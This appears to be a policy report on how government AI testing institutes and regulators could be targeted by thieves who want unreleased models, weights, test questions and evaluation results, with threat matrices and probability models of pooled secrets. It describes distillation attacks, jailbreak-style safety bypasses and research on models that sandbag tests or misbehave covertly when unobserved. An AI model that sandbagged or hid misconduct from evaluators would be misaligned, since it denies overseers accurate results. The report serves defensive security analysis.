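# Government AI Regulators and Testing Institutes as Targets for Hackers

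## What government AI bodies hold and why attackers would want it

Government AI testing institutes examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for chemical and biological weapons. The British government announced one in November 2023, the United States soon had its own, and in June 2026 Germany decided to create one. In the European Union, regulators with legal power over companies do related work. All of these bodies depend on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. These companies, called developers or labs, give testers confidential documents and let them use models that the public cannot yet use, sometimes with the safety filters switched off.

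Thieves would want these things from the developer, and a tester that holds them gives thieves a second place to look. It therefore matters whether testers and regulators can guard this material as well as the developers can, or at least as well as it deserves. Public announcements tend to blur the difference between access and custody. A tester with *access* may only be sending prompts to a model that runs on the developer's computers, while a tester with *custody* has a copy on its own computers. The developer can close a tester's account if a spy steals the password, but nobody can retrieve files that a spy has copied from a tester. Specialists grade access more finely, from AL1 (prompts only) to AL3 (full access to the model's inner numbers and to internal documents), but the first thing to ask is whether the tester has custody.

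### The bodies and their mandates

The main American tester is a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A presidential directive of 29 September 2026 then required federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026). The unit is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with developers date from the CAISI period, so the older name applies to them.

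CAISI works by voluntary agreement. Its mandate, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors in foreign models and chairs TRAINS, a taskforce that brings other agencies into the testing. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department (including ten of its laboratories), Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part.

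Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, expanded the role of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US military networks. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other offices, which models cross the threshold and count as "covered frontier models". Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that they cannot opt out of the assessment. They also may not learn the result, since the order has the agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

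Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The UK government founded it as the AI Safety Institute and stated in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. Competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what developers can tell one another, so the government suggested that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between them. This role would be useful for safety, but it would also mean that several companies' secrets pass through one set of computers.

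In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act together with national market surveillance authorities. Germany's central authority for this is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). Separately, Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI security institute. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, describes it as a "virtual institution" that starts from a nucleus of existing capacity at the Bundesnetzagentur and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). A ministry spokesperson confirmed in early August that the nucleus was operating. The government has not yet settled the institute's scope, legal form or location.

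LawAI notes that the Bundesnetzagentur could in theory use information a company had volunteered to the institute to ask the Commission for enforcement action against that company, which could affect what developers share. It therefore suggests that the institute give the two authorities only general findings and withhold developer-specific information. LawAI's concern is legal exposure, but keeping confidential material inside one body also leaves fewer copies for hackers to steal.

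Private organisations also evaluate AI. METR, a non-profit, measures what AI agents can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises outside assessments of AI for relying on vendors chosen by the companies being assessed. This criticism is usually about independence, but the arrangement also affects security, because a developer that picks its evaluator can decide in each contract what leaves its systems. A government body cannot accept such terms as easily, since part of its purpose is to check the developer.

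### The American agreements and the 30-day window

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with its predecessor in August 2024 and later renegotiated, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, so CAISI now has agreements with five developers. NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. PYMNTS described all 40 as tests before deployment. But NIST wrote that the agreements also cover assessment after release, and its count is of "such evaluations", so some of the 40 may have been of models already released.

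Two other terms in the announcement matter more to a thief. Developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do in the wrong hands if it refuses to answer. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government taking part.

The executive order added a second channel. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". That release can come well before the public launch. If a developer planned to give its model to a few infrastructure companies on 1 October and sell it to everyone on 1 December, the government could get access on 1 September, three months before the public and when almost nobody outside the developer has the model. A shorter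 gap between limited and public release occurred in 2026, before the framework existed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June at the government's request and won approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

That article disputes the word "voluntary". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. The Center for American Progress reads this as a warning to any developer considering declining, though the order itself rules out mandatory licensing. Either way, developers with something to lose will probably cooperate, and the government's holdings will grow as a result.

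The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but the framework that should define those requirements is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised it in August without releasing it. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it bars sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details of the framework, under which the models would be kept in high-security storage with limited staff access and detailed logs. If that is accurate, the government expects to hold models itself in at least some cases.

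### What the bodies hold, and where it sits

The most obvious thing these bodies hold is access to models before their public release. In April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding because of its hacking abilities, while CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The NSA's British counterparts said they had access through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the NSA and Mythos. These reports do not establish whether the agencies had local copies of the model or connected to it remotely.

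In the United States, NIST's May announcement also did not specify whether CAISI runs the models on its own machines. The clause on classified environments is a hint, because classified networks generally have no connection to the public internet. A test there would need either a copy of the model or a dedicated service inside the government's perimeter. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in August that the agency wants access to "all the models". He would not disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) listed the forms that access might take: a service under the company's control, a version inside a government environment, or access for security testing of classified networks. The question hardly arises yet for the German institute, which by LawAI's account still has to persuade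 developers to share unreleased models.

A thief needs only a stolen login to exploit the reduced-safeguard models that testers use. The login gives access to answers that the public version refuses to give because the developer judged them too dangerous. If the model runs on the developer's systems, the developer can still watch for unusual use and shut the account.

No such remedy exists for stolen model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely and can usually train away any remaining refusals. No official US announcement confirms that an agency holds a frontier developer's secret weights, and the reported storage terms are the strongest public sign that one might. Many of the models that governments test already have public weights. CAISI has evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both Chinese open-weight models that anyone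 can download, so an attacker would gain nothing by stealing its copies. The White House left open models out of its framework.

The evaluator holds the test questions from the start, because it or its supplier writes them. They have to stay secret because a developer that trains on them gets a meaningless score. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform will grade models on exclusive data. NIST is separately launching a "sequestered testbed" for researchers, and the NSA's benchmark is classified. Some questions are also dangerous to read. The UK government argued for a public institute on the grounds that national security tests need "very sensitive knowledge", and a good set of questions about nerve agents reveals part of what its writers know. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry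 risk that it had built through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Even if the published version reveals nothing, the working material for a test like this passes through a contractor's systems as well as the government's.

Evaluators always hold their own evaluation results in some form. These record what a model can do and how testers got round its safeguards. In the United States, they have also become more secret. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd's office wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to let publication continue as far as possible. Publication did not stop entirely, as NIST's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released a week after those reports. But each finding that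 CAISI keeps private instead of publishing gives intruders more to steal.

When testers use a hacking model on real systems, the results can be more sensitive than the model itself. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An enemy who obtained the results would learn of any weaknesses found in either the US or the foreign networks.

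Regulators hold mostly documents. Once a company submits a confidential filing, meaning a non-public document given to a public authority, the authority has custody of it. The exception is when the company keeps the document and lets officials read it there. Some of these documents describe the developer's own security. Britain's founding paper listed "the adequacy of cybersecurity measures" as a subject for evaluation, along with insecure model weights, and an honest report on that subject is in effect a list of ways to break in. The American order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, with the NSA, CISA and volunteers from industry, that finds and confirms software vulnerabilities and coordinates the patches. Until those patches are ready, such a clearinghouse holds a list of confirmed flaws in other people's software.

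### Theft, tampering and disruption

Security specialists sort the harm an intruder can do into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A loss of confidentiality here might mean that someone copies CAISI's results on an unreleased model and learns which tricks defeat the model's safeguards before the developer has fixed them.

Integrity means that records remain true. If an intruder lowered a model's score on the classified benchmark until it fell below the NSA's threshold, the director would have no reason to designate the model. The developer, who may never see the assessment, could not point out that the score looked odd. The order's secrecy seems to have the side effect of removing outsiders who would catch a falsified result.

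[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "Secrecy has a side effect here, since it removes the outsiders who would catch a falsified result."]

Political pressure could also distort test results. In November 2026, the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the administration would alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the unit more prominence and money. Political pressure is a different problem from hacking, but if outsiders already doubt a body's results, it will have trouble convincing them after a break-in that nobody changed anything.

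Availability means systems work when people need them. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. No attacker was involved, but the episode shows how events outside a tester's control can stop a test programme. Malicious software that locked a tester's computers for two weeks would use up about half of a 30-day testing window, and the developer would then have to wait or release a half-tested model.

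### Who would attack

Criminals want things they can use or sell quickly, such as a reduced-safeguard model that writes working attacks or a catalogue of unpatched flaws. Stolen weights are less convenient because a gang would have to find the hardware to run them, though it could sell them instead.

A rival developer would want to know what a competitor's next model can do and where it fails, weeks before launch. Large companies seldom break into government networks, so a rival would more plausibly get this information from someone who changes jobs, or from a state that steals it and passes it to its own industry.

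Insiders already have logins, and the order requires its access terms to cover insider risk. The number of possible insiders rises with each agency that joins the testing. High turnover adds to the risk, because each departing employee leaves an account that must be closed and still remembers what they learned on the job. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and other staff have also left.

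States are the most patient attackers and have the most to gain. They can run stolen weights at scale, and they would like to know what American testers have found in those states' own models. Budd's letter cites theft of technology by adversaries. It also cites attempts by state actors to insert malicious instructions or corrupted data into American systems, which would be attacks on integrity.

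| Asset | Who holds it | Worst plausible result of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Access to an unreleased model | CAISI, the NSA, UK AISI, private evaluators | An attacker uses a strong hacking model before defenders have patched |
| Reduced-safeguard model | CAISI; custody not public | Help with weapons or intrusions that the public version refuses |
| Model weights | Developers; government copies unconfirmed | Permanent use of the model, with no way to recall it |
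| Secret test questions | NIST, the NSA, contractors | Developers train to the test; dangerous knowledge spreads |
| Evaluation results | CAISI, the NSA, UK AISI | A guide to defeating safeguards, or to holes in military networks |
| Confidential filings | EU AI Office, national authorities | Rivals or states obtain several companies' trade secrets |
| Accounts of developers' security, unpatched flaws | Evaluators that review security; the US clearinghouse | A route into the developers themselves |

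## What expert threat analysis says about each kind of access

The most detailed public study of what an attacker could do with a tester's access is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published in May by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It reports the results of three online workshops that RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce held between October and December 2025, and of the taskforce's individual consultations with experts. The 39 participants included AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and developers' staff.

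Google sponsored the project, and RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists one person from Google and one from Google DeepMind among the members, alongside people from evaluators such as METR and Irregular. Google has a stake in how such a report describes the danger, since it lets outsiders test its models and a leak would harm it. The report states that the views are its authors' own.

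### What a tester sees at AL1, AL2 and AL3

The report's scale of access comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026).

At AL1, or black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers. The tester may also see the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), try snapshots from different stages of training and switch off the filters that screen questions and answers. The developer supplies basic documents, such as a list of safeguards. At AL2, or grey-box access, the tester can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word. At AL3, or white-box access, the tester can also see the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and its gradients,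 which show how small changes inside the model would alter the output. The developer also supplies full internal test reports and details of the training data. As of January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Even the modest additions at AL2 can reveal how wide a model's network is. The model's last step turns a list of perhaps a few thousand internal numbers into a score for each of the roughly hundred thousand word fragments it could produce next. However many lists of scores an outsider collects, they can vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers, so counting those ways gives the network's width. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to work out this kind of detail.

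The scale measures how far a tester can see into a model, which is a poor guide to what a thief could do with the same access. Charnock and colleagues put "helpful-only" models, a type of reduced-safeguard model, at AL1, so the lowest level can include one of the most dangerous things a tester receives. The scale also doesn't record who holds the weights. Developers can offer some white-box tools through an interface while keeping the weights on their own servers, so an AL3 tester may have no file worth stealing. The two papers also apply the labels differently. Raw chain of thought is AL1 in the original and AL2 in RUSI's version, so an agreement that promised "AL1 access" would still have to list what that includes.

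### Seven risks and the matrix

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. Model theft means getting a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training a second model on the first one's answers. Capability reconstruction means stealing enough know-how about the training data and methods to build something similar. Model manipulation alters the model for everyone who uses it afterwards, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Safety bypass, or jailbreaking, uses crafted inputs to get past the model's refusals without changing the model.

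The remaining categories would be familiar to any office's IT department. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Credential compromise is the theft of a login. Access persistence means that somebody uses an account that still works after the job is over.

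Distillation requires only the ability to ask a model questions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. An evaluator's account may well send more than that in a normal day of automated testing, so a thief using one would have less need to spread the exchanges across many accounts.

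The Access–Risk Matrix, the core of the report, rates how much different kinds of access contribute to these risks. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues did not rate pairs marked with a dash.

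| Kind of access | Level | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | AL1–AL2 | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | AL2–AL3 | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing model internals | AL2–AL3 | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
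| Configuration, such as system prompts | AL1–AL2 | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | AL1–AL2 | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

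They also rate weaponisation, the use of a model to do harm in the real world, and treat it as an outcome of the other risks.

The main finding of the threat analysis is that every kind of access carries some risk. The ability to change a model's internals carries the most, because an attacker can tamper with the model's behaviour directly. Stolen credentials and lingering accounts make the other threats worse, so the analysis treats managing logins and revoking access as core protections for any evaluation.

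Overall, the experts ranked asking questions and seeing evaluation results low. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the individual ratings, because each of those two kinds of access has a high rating and configuration has none. The ratings measure how much each kind of access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. A government tester should pay more attention to the individual ratings than to the overall ranking. For example, evaluation results are rated high for accidental exposure, and a tester always holds its own results.

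### A stolen login compared with stolen weights

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) grades threats to remote testing on five levels by the attacker's resources, from hobbyists to state campaigns. It places phishing for a tester's password on the second level, within reach of professional but opportunistic hackers. For example, a hacker could use a fake login page to steal a tester's password to a reduced-safeguard version of an unreleased model that runs on the developer's servers.

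The thief can use the model until the developer closes the account, and can keep the answers afterwards. The developer may be slow to notice, because real testers also ask for malware and dangerous chemistry, though an unusual location, time or volume of requests might raise suspicion. If nobody notices the theft, the login works until its expiry date, if there is one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, so a login tied to a test of that length would give the thief about four weeks at most.

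If the tester had a copy of the weights, a thief could steal that instead. Tlaie and Farrell put a state operation that breaks into an evaluator's systems to steal weights at the top level of their scale. The weights are also a bigger prize. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote in 2024 that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Any safeguards on the tester's copy would offer little protection, since the thief could remove them.

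Closing an account can't cut off someone who has stolen the weights, though the weights may lose value as better models appear. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a RAND researcher, said that how much this limits the damage depends on what the attacker wants. A state trying to keep pace with American labs would probably find last year's weights disappointing. A group that wanted help with one particular weapon would care much less, because the stolen model stays as capable as it was when taken.

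A stolen login with fine-tuning rights falls between these cases. The thief could train away the safeguards on the developer's machines and keep using the altered model, but the developer could still delete it. The severity of a theft therefore depends more on who holds the model than on the level of access.

### Why give testers deep access at all

Letting testers only prompt a model carries the least risk of leaks. Most outside testing of frontier models still works through an external interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026). But models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them, a problem evaluators call evaluation awareness.

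Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who can only send prompts cannot run this check, because it requires editing the reasoning. Reading the reasoning can also miss test awareness. When Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.

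Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have, at minimum, raw reasoning, fine-tuning, reduced-safeguard versions and activations. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would gain from this access, but its view is widespread. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies in which testing only a model's outputs missed some risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It adds that developers and testers have not yet put much of that infrastructure in place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to see non-public information about the whole company, including its training processes and how it makes decisions.

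Deeper access does not always produce better answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest over sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. One team built models that hid their abilities, some of which escaped black-box detection by imitating weaker models. The other team, working under time pressure, classified one model in five correctly, and two in five once it could also train the models. Training worked much better for undoing the hiding. A single correct demonstration on the right kind of task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. The paper notes that these models were artificial and may have been easier to unlock than real ones. The training that worked was a form of fine-tuning, which belongs to AL2 and can run on the developer's servers, so a tester could use it without holding the weights.

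The first key recommendation in RUSI's online summary is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation", which is some evidence that Google's sponsorship did not tilt the report towards keeping testers out. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues go further and call AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because they consider its risks modest and manageable with ordinary safeguards. Their argument is reasonable for a tester that connects to the developer's servers, but it relies more on practice in other industries than on trials with AI models, and it assumes that both sides apply the safeguards properly.

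### The proposed controls, and what carries over to governments

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls. The technical ones include hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically and environments that block file exports. The procedural ones include staff screening, session logging and a checklist for closing accounts. Contracts would require evaluators to have their own security assessed before receiving access, to report breaches and to destroy data after the evaluation. They list no control for model manipulation, the risk that makes write access so dangerous, although sandboxed fine-tuning, which they propose as a remedy for jailbreaks, would help with it.

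The paper describes its ratings as indicative and based on published research, reported incidents and expert consultation. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and developers disclose too few incidents for anyone to check how common the others are. Many of the real examples come from settings other than model evaluation. WormGPT, the example for model manipulation, is a criminal chatbot built from a freely available model, so it is little evidence of what a dishonest tester might do.

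The report also explicitly excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement, covering only evaluation companies and independent researchers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June commentary, likewise treats access by governments and by independent evaluators separately.

Some conclusions carry over easily to governments because they depend on the kind of access, not on who has it. A stolen login works the same way at a company or an agency, and both need to close accounts when staff leave. The warning about low access levels matters especially for CAISI, which frequently receives models with reduced safeguards. For a regulator that mostly holds documents, the relevant rows of the matrix are training data and evaluation results, both rated high for accidental exposure.

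The threat may be worse for a government body because foreign intelligence services already have reasons to break into government networks. The matrix doesn't account for how attractive the holder is as a target. It also covers each arrangement separately, so it omits the added danger when a single agency holds material from several developers.

The controls carry over less well. A developer can refuse access to a private evaluator that fails a security assessment, and it could try to negotiate similar terms with CAISI, whose testing is voluntary. It has much less leverage with the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. Hurel and colleagues also make the developer responsible for the technical controls against every risk on their list, including login security. That makes sense while the model runs on the developer's servers. If a government keeps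 a copy in its own high-security storage, as the leaked American framework reportedly envisages, the agency would have to handle those controls.

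## The added risk when one body holds every developer's secrets

A thief who breaks into a government body that tests five companies' models could reach all five companies' secrets at once.

### A simple model of pooled secrets

Suppose each of n developers has a chance p of losing its secrets to thieves in any given year. Thieves then steal from np developers a year on average, and if the thefts are independent, the chance that they steal from all n in the same year is pⁿ.

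Each of n developers has a yearly chance p of a break-in, and a regulator that holds copies of all their secrets has its own yearly chance q. A developer's secrets stay safe only if thieves fail at both the developer and the regulator. If break-ins are independent, the chance that a developer's secrets leak is therefore 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q − pq, and the expected number of developers exposed is n(p + q − pq). All n lose their secrets in the same year if thieves get into the regulator, or if they fail there but succeed at every developer. The chance of that is q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

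Five developers have agreements with CAISI. Suppose each has a 10% chance (p) of losing its secrets in a given year through a breach of its own systems, and the regulator has a 5% chance (q) of losing all of them. Both percentages are invented. Without the regulator, an average of 0.5 developers a year lose their secrets. With it, the average is 0.725. The chance that at least one developer loses its secrets rises only from 41% to 44%, but the chance that all five lose them in the same year rises from 0.001%, or once in 100,000 years, to about 5%, or once in 20 years.

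The regulator in this example is half as likely to be robbed as any developer, but it still adds to the risk of theft because the developers keep their own copies. If the regulator were only as secure as the developers (q = 10%), the average would almost double, to 0.95. Limiting the increase in the average to a tenth would require a q of about 1.1%, roughly a ninth of the developers' rate.

Each developer's own risk rises from 10% to 14.5%, which it might accept in exchange for good relations with the government. The chance that everyone's secrets leak together rises much more, but most of that harm would fall on the public, so developers negotiating one at a time have little reason to bargain over it.

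### Partial copies, deletion and shared causes

A regulator usually holds only part of what a developer has. If it holds a fifth of each developer's material, measured by value to a thief, the average loss is equivalent to 0.545 developers a year, instead of 0.725 if it held everything. The chance that all five lose something in the same year is still 5%, but the chance that all five lose everything drops back to 0.001%. The share is measured by value because a forty-page report on how testers got round a model's safeguards may account for much of what a thief wants, even if it is a tiny fraction of the developer's files.

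Deletion helps in a similar way. A file that the regulator deletes after 30 days faces a risk of about 0.4% there, compared with 5% for a file it keeps all year. Companies also release models at different times, so a thief who broke in on a random day would find one or two developers' material instead of five. Deletion works poorly against an intruder who stays hidden for months and can copy each developer's files as they arrive.

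The assumption that break-ins are independent is the weakest part of the model. Developers and governments buy much of the same software, and one flaw in a common product could let hackers into all of them. Suppose such an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, and everybody's overall risk stays the same. The chance that all five developers lose their secrets is then 2% without a regulator and 5% with one. That is a 2.5-fold increase, compared with 5,000-fold in the independent case. The average number of developers losing their secrets each year is 0.64, lower than before, because some of the regulator's break-ins now fall in years when the developers would have lost their secrets anyway.

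| Invented case (five developers, p = 10%) | Average developers exposed per year | Chance that all five are exposed in one year |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.5 | 0.001% |
| Regulator with full copies, q = 5% | 0.725 | 5% |
| Regulator with full copies, q = 10% | 0.95 | 10% |
| Regulator with a fifth of the material, q = 5% | 0.545 (as full losses) | 5% lose something, 0.001% lose everything |
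| Full copies, q = 5%, with a 2% chance of a flaw common to all | 0.64 | 5% (2% without the regulator) |

One break-in can also lead to others. Suppose a regulator holds only descriptions of five developers' defences, and a thief who reads them has a 30% chance of breaking into each developer that year instead of 10%. The average number of developers robbed rises only from 0.5 to 0.55, but the chance that thieves rob all five rises about thirteenfold, to 0.013%. That chance is still tiny, though the increase comes from a few documents that contain no models or test results.

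### Why the pool can be worth more than its parts

So far the model has treated five developers' secrets as worth five times one developer's. For some material that is too low.

The simplest added risk is that a thief could compare companies. Someone who stole five companies' results from the same tests would learn how good each unreleased model is at hacking, and also which company leads, by how much and on which skills. A foreign government could use that to decide which company to steal from next.

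Pooled results can also reveal weaknesses that several safeguards share. If a tester tries 200 tricks on five models, twelve of them might defeat four of the five. Each developer's report would list only the tricks that worked on its own model, so only someone with all the reports could identify those twelve, which are also the ones most likely to work on the next model. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who can fine-tune models and inspect safety classifiers (the filters that screen questions and answers) learn "bypass strategies" and classifier weaknesses that would help attackers if they leaked. They don't discuss how useful a collection of these from several companies would be, so the added risk from pooling them is an inference.

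Even without a theft, evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A tester who has seen how one lab arranges its classifiers may suggest the same arrangement to its competitor and not remember where the idea came from. The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues list include separating duties and showing evaluators only what their role requires. Both would reduce the risk of concentrating secrets. But an institute that kept a separate team for each developer would find it harder to notice weaknesses common to all of them, and finding those is one of the best reasons to have a central tester.

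American secrecy rules have long recognised that a collection can be more sensitive than its parts. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, let officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it revealed an additional association or relationship that met the standard for classification and that the separate items did not reveal. Under that rule, five unclassified test reports could in principle become one classified folder. But the rule only permits classification, so an official has to notice the added sensitivity. It also covers only national security information, which leaves out much of what a company would call a trade secret.

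For some material, each additional item is worth less to a thief. A thief who wants the most capable model needs one set of weights, and the fourth-best model adds little. The argument that a pool is worth more than the sum of its parts is strongest for test results, bypass methods and lists of software flaws. Governments are more likely to hold these than weights.

### The case for one well-defended store

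One site is easier to defend than several. Suppose five small evaluators each hold one developer's secrets and each has a 15% chance of a break-in every year. Together they would lose an average of 0.75 developers' secrets a year. A single agency holding all five developers' secrets, with a 5% yearly risk, would lose an average of 0.25. But the chance of losing all five developers' secrets in the same year would be 5% with the agency, compared with 0.008% with the small evaluators if their break-ins are independent.

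Which arrangement is better depends on how much worse it is to lose all the secrets together than separately. With these numbers, the agency is better unless the whole pool is worth more than three times the sum of its parts. That threshold is roughly the ratio of the two break-in risks (15% to 5%), so an agency ten times as secure as the small evaluators would be better up to a pool worth about ten times the sum of its parts. The case for or against centralisation therefore depends on both the relative break-in risks and the extra value of the pool, and neither is easy to measure.

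The NSA is the best American candidate for storing developers' secrets securely. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the top models by attacking them. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the agency probably holds more sensitive results than the published agreements suggest. But skill at breaking into other people's systems doesn't guarantee safe storage. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a valid login, took a large cache of the agency's documents in 2013, and in 2015 hackers stole personnel files from another central government store, the US Office of Personnel Management.

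Two things weaken the case for centralising. First, a richer target attracts more and better attackers, so an agency that looks three times safer than a small evaluator may lose that advantage once it holds every developer's secrets. Second, the arithmetic depends on the central store replacing the weaker ones. It could replace the small evaluators' stores, but developers would still have to keep their own secrets in order to work.

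The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of organisations that hold a copy of a file. If m organisations hold it, each with an independent yearly risk q, the chance that it leaks from at least one of them in a year is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. When q is 5%, that chance is 5% for one holder, 9.75% for two, 23% for five and 40% for ten. This could matter in the EU, where many national authorities might exchange files. If each of the more than ten agencies in CAISI's testing taskforce saved its own copy of a report, the risk would be at least 40% at the same q. If they all read it on one system, m would stay at one, though each extra login would raise that system's q a little.

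Holders also differ in how likely they are to be breached. If nine holders each have a 1% chance of a breach and a tenth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one breach is 27%, and most of that comes from the tenth. Sharing a file with another careful agency therefore adds little risk, and finding the careless holder matters more than improving the other nine.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

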